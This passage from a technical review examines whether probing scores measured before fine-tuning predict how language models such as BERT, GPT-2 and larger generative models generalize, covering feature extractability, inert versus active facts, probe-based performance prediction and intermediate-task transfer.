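For BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the ratio predicted performance better than either description length alone. For T5, the target's description length alone was a much better predictor than the ratio. The GloVe network could learn only 11 of the 20 tasks, and none of its correlations were significant. When the target was clearly easier to extract than the shortcut, the pretrained models learned the right rule even if no training example contradicted the shortcut.

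This account fits the results on HANS. Examples that contradict word overlap make up about 0.07% of MNLI's training set, which is below the lowest nonzero rate that Lovering and colleagues tested. Min and colleagues corrected BERT's errors on subject-object swaps by adding pairs that would more than double that share. But neither group measured the relative extractability of word overlap and semantic roles in MNLI, so the agreement is only suggestive.

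Lovering and colleagues' result is less relevant to ordinary probing because of how they measured extractability. To compute a description length, they trained all of the model's weights to detect the feature, so the measure is closer to a short trial of fine-tuning than to a probe score. For the target feature, the model had to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut, which is also the hardest part of the final task. A linear probe on frozen vectors might predict generalization less well.

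They also note that they have not shown a causal relationship. To test for one, they suggest making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning, for example by first training the model on parsing, and checking whether the fine-tuned model then uses the feature more.

### The same pattern in reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for giving a film review a positive continuation if the prompt contained the target feature and a negative continuation if it didn't. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the shortcut was the word "review" before the rating.

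When no training prompt contradicted the shortcut, GPT-2 earned more reward on prompts with only one of the two features if the target feature was relatively easy to extract. When the target was harder to extract, the model also needed more contradicting examples to earn a high reward on prompts with only the shortcut. The rate it needed was 1% in one task, 5% in a harder one and 50% in the hardest of the three.

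The results were weaker for prompts with only the target, which never occurred in training. More evidence against the shortcut clearly helped with these prompts in only one task. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response to each kind of training prompt instead of the target rule. They excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results apply only to runs where training broadly worked.

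*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that it is not straightforward to extend extractability to in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt and its weights don't change.

### From Paris and Europe to Paris and crab

The most extensive recent evidence uses frozen linear probes and larger generative models. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) asked which of a model's known facts can support new learning.

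They began with a known relation, such as the one that links places to continents, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". If *e*(*u*) is the original answer for a subject *u*, and π is the random assignment of labels, the new relation is

*u* → π(*e*(*u*))

Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned the model on sentences about an invented novel in which each place has an animal emblem. The emblem depends on the place's continent, so the emblem of Paris is "crab" because Paris is in Europe. The sentences gave the emblems of some places but never mentioned continents or explained the rule. Mehri and Schütze then asked for the emblem of a place they had held out, such as Munich. A model that had built on what it knew about continents could answer "crab", while one that had only memorized the training examples would have to guess.

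The study covered 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning updated all the weights for 20 epochs, and every model learned its training examples perfectly. A failure to learn the labels therefore does not explain the differences on held-out subjects.

Mehri and Schütze measured linear readability before fine-tuning by taking the pretrained model's vector for the last token of each subject's name, reducing it to 16 numbers, and training a linear probe to predict the original answer, such as the continent. They scored the probe only on subjects it had not seen, chose the layer without using those subjects, and subtracted the score of always giving the most common answer. They did not use the subjects held out from fine-tuning at any step.

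Within each model, the correlation across the 70 relations between this score and accuracy on held-out subjects was 0.87 to 0.92. Some relations might do well on both measures for simpler reasons, so Mehri and Schütze also calculated partial correlations. For a single control *z*, the partial correlation between *x* and *y* is

*r*(*x*, *y* | *z*) = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ_z *r*ᵧ_z) / √((1 − *r*ₓ_z²)(1 − *r*ᵧ_z²))

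which measures the relationship that remains after removing what *z* can predict linearly about each of them.

| Control | Lowest of the 11 models | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| How well the model recalls the original facts | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Number of possible answers | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Number of training subjects | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Frequency of the subjects in a large text collection | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
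| All four together | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Recall of the original facts was a weaker predictor of accuracy on held-out subjects. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.74, and it dropped to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for linear readability. A model can thus state a set of facts correctly and still be unable to build on them. Mehri and Schütze call such facts "inert" and use "active" for facts that do support new learning.

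The result also held for categories other than animals. In the smallest model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when the labels came from 13 other categories, such as artifacts. Three runs with different label assignments and random seeds gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92.

The models' errors also partly matched the probe's rankings. If a fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, one can translate the answer back to Asia and check whether the probe also ranked Asia highly. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5% of 37,571 errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling the wrong answers among subjects. It was among the pretrained model's top three in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. This evidence is useful because it concerns individual subjects, not only averages over relations, but the probe leaves most of the errors unexplained.

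The correlations are high partly because the probe and the fine-tuned model have almost the same task. A linear probe treats its labels as arbitrary categories, so renaming the label "Europe" to "crab" would not change its score. The score therefore also shows how well a linear classifier on the frozen model would learn the new relation. Mehri and Schütze in effect compare that classifier with fine-tuning the whole model on the same groups of subjects. Probing for part of speech and testing on HANS are much less similar tasks, so there is no reason to expect a correlation of 0.9 between them.

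The study also concerns facts rather than grammar. Its held-out subjects come from the same relations as the training subjects, so the topic and domain do not change, although the test sentences are worded slightly differently. Mehri and Schütze did not refit the probes after fine-tuning, so they did not measure how probe scores changed. They also did not alter how readable a relation was, so a property outside their four controls could still explain part of the association.

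### Predicting fine-tuned scores from three probes

Choosing among pretrained models calls for a different prediction, which is how well each model will do after fine-tuning. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) tried to predict this from probe scores taken before fine-tuning. They probed the CLS vector, or its equivalent, at 12 layers for seven properties, including tense, swapped neighbouring words and the depth of the syntax tree. This gave 84 scores per model.

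They had only five original models: RoBERTa, its multilingual version XLM-R, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. To get more, they trained all but XLNet on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500 to 6,000 steps and kept five damaged versions of each, for a total of 25 models. They then predicted performance on six tasks by linear regression, with cross-validation, and compared the error with that of a regression on random numbers:

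error reduction = (RMSE_random − RMSE_probe) / RMSE_random

where RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. The best set of three probe scores reduced the error by 42% on RTE, 48% on MRPC and 73% to 81% on CoLA, SST-2, QNLI and QQP, except that the figure for CoLA was 76%.

These reductions probably overstate what the probes can do. Zhu and colleagues searched all 95,284 possible sets of three scores for each task and reported the best, but they don't describe a comparable search among sets of random numbers. With 25 models and so many candidates, some sets will fit well by chance. The selection was also unstable, since only 2 of the 18 scores selected across the six tasks stayed the same when Zhu and colleagues probed with 400 examples per class instead of 1,200.

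The models' shared origins are another problem. On QQP, RoBERTa and its damaged versions all scored above 90%, while most other models scored around 80%, so any probe score that separates the RoBERTa family from the rest would predict QQP performance well. Zhu and colleagues tested whether three probe scores could identify a model's family and found an accuracy of at most 8%, whereas always answering "RoBERTa" would give 24%. Such a low accuracy is hard to interpret and does not rule out the problem. Training on scrambled text could also be a common cause that lowers both probe scores and task performance.

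Even reliable predictions would not be evidence of how well a model generalizes to unfamiliar data, because the predicted scores come from the tasks' ordinary development sets, which are in-distribution. Zhu and colleagues call their probing data "out-of-domain" only because it differs from the fine-tuning data. Agarwal and colleagues found that, across 32 pretrained models, syntactic probe scores did not significantly predict accuracy on grammar tests.

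### Changing the starting point with an intermediate task

Comparing versions of one model avoids differences in architecture and pretraining. Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa-large on 11 intermediate tasks, one task per copy. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each resulting model on each of 10 target tasks and 25 probing tasks, and repeated everything three times. This shows whether intermediate training that improves a linguistic skill also improves performance on the target tasks.

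Training on one intermediate task, a set of commonsense reading questions, raised the average target score by 2.6 points, while training on another, QQP, lowered it by 7.1. Target scores correlated most strongly with scores on probing tasks about meaning, such as coreference and the relations between nouns. They had no significant correlation with scores on most probing tasks about simple properties of a sentence, such as tense and length.

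Three sentence-level tasks were exceptions: detecting swapped words, replaced words and swapped clauses. They resemble RoBERTa's pretraining task of predicting hidden words. For replaced words and swapped clauses, the correlation came almost entirely from intermediate tasks that hurt RoBERTa's performance on the target tasks. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest that these intermediate tasks hurt performance by making RoBERTa forget part of what it had learned in pretraining.

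This is some of the most direct support for the idea that forgetting harms later learning. But unlike in ordinary probing, Pruksachatkun and colleagues updated the whole model on each probing task, so a score measures how well the model could learn the property again. After training on QQP, the model detected swapped words about 97.6% of the time, 0.1 points less than without intermediate training. By contrast, Mehrafarin and colleagues' linear probes could recover almost none of this information from a smaller BERT trained on QQP.

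Some of the fine-tuning runs also failed. After QQP, the average part-of-speech score fell from 98.1 to 0.7. This drop is very unlikely to reflect a loss of linguistic information, because the model could still detect swapped words. Failed runs can create correlations between probing and target tasks, because a model that has become hard to train will do badly on both. The lack of a correlation for many syntactic properties is weak evidence too, since their scores barely varied between intermediate tasks. The target scores, like those of Zhu and colleagues, come from ordinary validation data.

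### Predicting across relations, models and runs

Mehri and Schütze found a correlation across relations, which could help a developer judge which new facts a given model will extend to other cases. It does not show that a model with higher average readability will generalize better than another model. Lovering and colleagues likewise compared pairs of features within each model. In both studies, the architecture and pretraining were the same for every data point in each correlation.

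Models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so a relationship that holds within each model may disappear or reverse when results from different models are combined.

An example from image models shows how large this effect can be. In *OOD-Probe*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) trained networks with methods meant to improve generalization to new kinds of image, then probed them for the source of each image, such as which collection it came from. On one dataset, VLCS, the correlation between the last probe's accuracy and performance on unfamiliar images was +0.87 with all training methods combined. Calculated separately for each method, the correlation was negative for 17 of the 21 methods listed, including −0.87 for ordinary training. The separate correlations rest on few data points, but a prediction based on the combined figure would get the direction wrong within most methods.

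A probing score from before fine-tuning cannot explain why runs that start from the same model generalize differently. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned share the same *S*₀, but their HANS scores vary widely. Only something that differs between runs, such as the probing change or the order of the training examples, could explain that variation.

None of these studies directly tests whether the level before fine-tuning predicts generalization better than the change does. That would require fine-tuning several pretrained checkpoints many times each, refitting the probes and estimating both effects together:

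OOD score = β₀ + β₁*S*₀ + β₂(*S*₁ − *S*₀) + ε

Comparing different checkpoints would provide the evidence about β₁, and comparing runs from the same checkpoint would provide the cleanest evidence about β₂. So far, the evidence that the level predicts generalization is stronger than the evidence that the change does, but most of it comes from experiments that never measured the change.
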